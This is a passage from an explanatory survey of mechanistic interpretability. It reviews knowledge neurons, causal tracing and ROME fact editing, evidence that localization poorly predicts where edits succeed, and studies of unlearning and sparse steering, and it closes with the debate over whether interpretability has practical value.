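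Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation should concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a chain of causes step by step, and be open to refutation. A well-controlled result for one unit can meet every criterion except the third, because it covers only one step. A circuit meets the third if researchers have tested its edges, but it makes few predictions beyond its own score unless they also state what its components do. An explanation that allows any map between the model and an algorithm fails the last criterion, because some map would fit any algorithm.

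| Result | Rung | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about Italy activate a feature | Association | What the feature responds to |
| Patching the feature moves the answer towards "Rome" | Intervention | One part and its effect |
| A circuit reproduces the behaviour | Intervention | Parts and connections that are enough for the behaviour |
| Swaps of every variable give the predicted outputs, and the controls fail | Intervention | An algorithm that fits the model on the tested inputs |

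The Dallas example falls between the last two rows. Replacing "Texas" with "California" and getting "Sacramento" is much like an interchange intervention on one proposed variable, the state. To test the algorithm properly, a researcher would swap the state between many pairs of cities and report how often the predicted capital appears, then do the same for the other variable, the request for a capital.

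## Does knowing where a behaviour sits help to change it or check it?

An explanation that doesn't give a full algorithm can still be useful if it helps people change a model's behaviour or check that a change has worked. Researchers first tested this by editing facts. If a model stores the capital of Ireland in particular neurons or weights, altering them should change its answer about the capital and little else.

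### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each MLP neuron at the blank with integrated gradients:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

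Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer, "Dublin", as a function of the neuron's activation. Since only one neuron varies, the integral equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron can score highly because it responds to the prompt's wording rather than to the fact. "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" therefore repeated the search on several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored well on most of them, about four per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations.

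Zeroing the neurons linked to a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect.

Dai and colleagues tried to rewrite facts by changing the output weights of the neurons linked to each one. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in only 34.4 per cent of cases, but the same edit to random neurons never succeeded, so the location mattered.

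Erasing a whole relation looked more promising. Zeroing the output weights of 20 neurons that recurred across facts about people's places of birth raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) by 107 per cent on those facts and by 1 per cent on other relations. For citizenship, the rises were 37 and 4 per cent.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, separated the search for a fact from the method of editing it. Their search, causal tracing, uses three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

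1. Run the prompt normally and store the internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one stored state at one token and layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

This is a form of denoising. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

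Meng and colleagues also held the MLP blocks at their noisy values while restoring a state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so those states must act through later MLP blocks. They propose that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. But the location depends partly on the noise, because Zhang and Nanda found no noticeable peak when they replaced words instead of adding noise.

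The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP block as a lookup table. The neurons' activations are the key, and the block's output is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a researcher would:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 random lead-in texts.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a".
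3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys are distributed in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other entries. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The effect on other keys is simplest when $C$ is the identity matrix and every key has length 1. In that case, a subject whose key is at right angles to $k_*$ keeps its old output. If its key has a dot product of 0.6 with $k_*$, its output shifts by 60 per cent of $v_* - Wk_*$. An edit can therefore also change the outputs for subjects that the model represents in a similar way.

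To test for this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects. Some results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | New answer beats the old one | The same on paraphrases | True answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
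| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. Knowledge neurons barely improved on the unedited model. ROME worked best, of the places the researchers tried, at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. They took this agreement as evidence that they had found where facts are stored.

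### Tracing does not predict the best layer to edit

The agreement held for averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it also held for individual facts. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods usually target. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing places there than for facts it places elsewhere.

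They used 652 facts that the model knew and edited each one at nine different layers. The success of an edit is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. They scaled the tracing effect in a similar way, from 0 when restoring a layer has no effect to 1 when it fully restores the right answer.

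At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and ROME's success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and both together explained 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The large share explained by the choice of layer may mostly reflect poor results at the last one. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, three other editing methods and GPT-2 XL.

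They also changed the editing problem to make it more like tracing:

| Problem | What the edit should do for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Raise the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Restore the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
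| Fact forcing | Raise the probability of "Spain" when the subject is noisy |

Across these problems and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance. It helped most in fact forcing, which has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

### Why both results can be true

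Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that supply it: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 16 to 20 normally put "Seattle" 5 points ahead of "Paris" in the logits. An edit at layer 6 that eventually adds 12 points to "Paris" will change the answer, even though layers 16 to 20 still raise "Seattle" relative to "Paris". ROME is well suited to this kind of edit because it searches for a $v_*$ that produces the desired final output, which includes whatever the later layers add.

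Tracing shows which states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where new information would change the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a researcher found where the model had stored the old fact. The tracing result could still be right, and Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average. Their tests cover only short English prompts about simple facts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

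If an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it, the model may still produce the old fact when prompted differently. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found signs of this. After ROME had changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but its advice for "tooth pain" did not change. On larger sets of such questions, ROME changed the edited statement at least 96 per cent of the time but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions of a fact need separate edits, so the failures on reversed statements may reflect how the model stores facts as well as a weakness in the method.

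Niu and colleagues also applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, they linked one neuron to "this" and "that", and another to "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is common before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Zeroing such neurons reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. These results support the claim that the plural neuron has an effect, but suggest that it reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

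Hase and colleagues conclude that understanding a model may not always help people change it. Niu and colleagues object that the editing methods used too little of what was already understood. Causal tracing had implicated both MLP blocks and attention, but ROME edits only an MLP block, so they recommend studying the whole circuit before editing. Their results show that the narrower approach has limits, but they did not test whether editing a circuit would work better.

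### Erasing information

Overriding a model's answer is enough to correct a fact, but not to remove private data or dangerous knowledge, because a later user may find another way to extract it. Knowing where information is stored could therefore matter more for removing it from a trained model, which is called unlearning, than for correcting a fact.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the MLP blocks that look up a fact from the later parts of the model that extract the requested attribute. It hypothesises that researchers should edit the lookup stage, because otherwise the information remains in the residual stream and an attacker could find another way to extract it. Methods that rank parts by their effect on one output may miss this distinction.

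Such ideas are hard to test in an ordinary model because nobody knows where the information is really stored. If one attribution method were used to define the location, a second could score well merely by agreeing with the first. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this by deciding in advance where to store the information. They further trained two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and allowed each group's data to change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. An unlearning method then had to remove the data of three groups and keep the data of the other three.

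The researchers measured precision by how often a randomly chosen weight from the right set showed more sign of editing than one from outside it. An indiscriminate edit would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of three existing methods, at 0.515, even though the researchers used the most favourable of several scoring rules for each method. SimNPO had also been the most successful of the three at suppressing the data in the model's answers, so a test of the outputs alone would have missed that it had hardly targeted the right weights.

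Boglioni and colleagues then gave a simple gradient method the true locations. Its precision score of 0.915 is unsurprising, because it could edit only the weights at those locations. In a more informative test, they attacked the edited models by training them on other people's details and then prompting them up to 200 times for each deleted profile. The models edited at the true locations leaked the fewest profiles for email addresses, but models edited with SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driving licence numbers.

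This is good evidence that knowing the right location can help, but not that current interpretability methods can find it. The researchers had also stored the data to be removed and the data to be kept in separate weights, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) shows that, with the data and algorithms held fixed, three unlearning methods all balanced forgetting and retaining better in models whose representations were more separate. Some of the success with known locations may therefore come from the separation and not from knowing the location.

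Results in ordinary models are mixed. A 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, cited by Boglioni and colleagues, found no causal link between targeting the parameters that localisation methods select and successful unlearning. But *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes people's identities from models that handle images and text, reports that the MLP layers it located were important for selective unlearning. It combined causal tracing with two other tests, one of which transplants weights, because tracing alone doesn't show where information is stored in an editable form. Adding a test on weights is a sensible response to Hase and colleagues' result, because it is closer to model editing than tracing is.

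*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads removes targeted capabilities, but it aims to find those heads, not to ensure that nobody can recover the capabilities. Anyone using this method for unlearning would also need to check performance on other tasks, because ablating component circuits often harms tasks besides their own.

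### Temporary changes and simpler methods

Steering leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers can judge it directly by comparing it with simpler ways of getting the same behaviour, such as asking for it in the prompt. On AxBench, the benchmark for steered text, plain prompting still did much better than SAE steering, even after Arad and colleagues selected better features.

Steering has since improved through a different choice of units. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, change a small number of coordinates in the outputs of attention heads, which they call neurons. To make a model translate English words into French, for example, they:

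1. Record how each coordinate differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none.
2. Multiply each difference by a gradient, as in an attribution score, to estimate how much adding it would raise the right answer's logit.
3. Select the coordinates with the highest estimates.
4. Repeatedly revise which coordinates to change and by how much, with all the current changes in place.

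The last step matters because the first estimates are unreliable. In Llama-3.2-3B, even some of the 16 coordinates with the highest estimates lowered the right answer's logit when the researchers changed them. The best strength for changing one coordinate also depended on how they changed another in a different layer.

Ernst and colleagues report that, across 12 tasks and three models, changing between 1 and 64 attention-head coordinates, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the total, was typically enough to make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. The method did better than adding a single dense direction and often matched a prompt with ten examples. On AxBench, they report results similar to those of recent steering methods when they change more coordinates.

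This shows that a precise intervention can work, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally does the task. The search selects coordinates for their effect on the output, like the optimised directions that Makelov and colleagues warned about. The search also needs examples with correct answers, and a user with ten of them can often get the same result by putting them in the prompt. Steering may still be worthwhile if it saves space in the prompt or works where instructions fail, provided its side effects are acceptable.

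Marks and colleagues' profession classifier is a better case for knowing what the parts represent. Gender and profession always went together in its training data, so further training on the same data could not establish which of the two the classifier should use, but a person could tell them apart by reading the feature labels. Knowing the location helped here because the labels supplied information missing from the data, and because the aim was to remove a cue rather than insert a new answer.

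### The dispute over practical value

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAEs lower priority after disappointing results. SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

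Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott responded to both events in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which also describes DeepMind's results. They argue that neural networks, like the weather, are complex systems that people understand better through large-scale patterns than through individual parts. They also argue that because a leading model takes up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave most of it out, including rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

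They also cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers took months to find a group of parts involved in a single task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the returns from more than a decade of such work have been "roughly nonexistent" and that it should receive fewer resources.

The argument about compression is convincing against attempts to explain a whole model in a few sentences, but it is weaker against limited uses. For example, removing a gender cue from a classifier requires knowing which features represent gender, but not how the rest of the model works. The point about rare cases still applies to limited uses when safety is at stake, because a feature that detects harmful requests in ordinary examples may miss unusual ones.

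Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change behaviour. They say it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, although Hendrycks helped to develop it and the essay doesn't compare it with simpler methods. Representation engineering also reads and changes directions inside the model, so the disagreement is mainly about whether one must first break the model's computation into small parts, and less about whether to look inside it.
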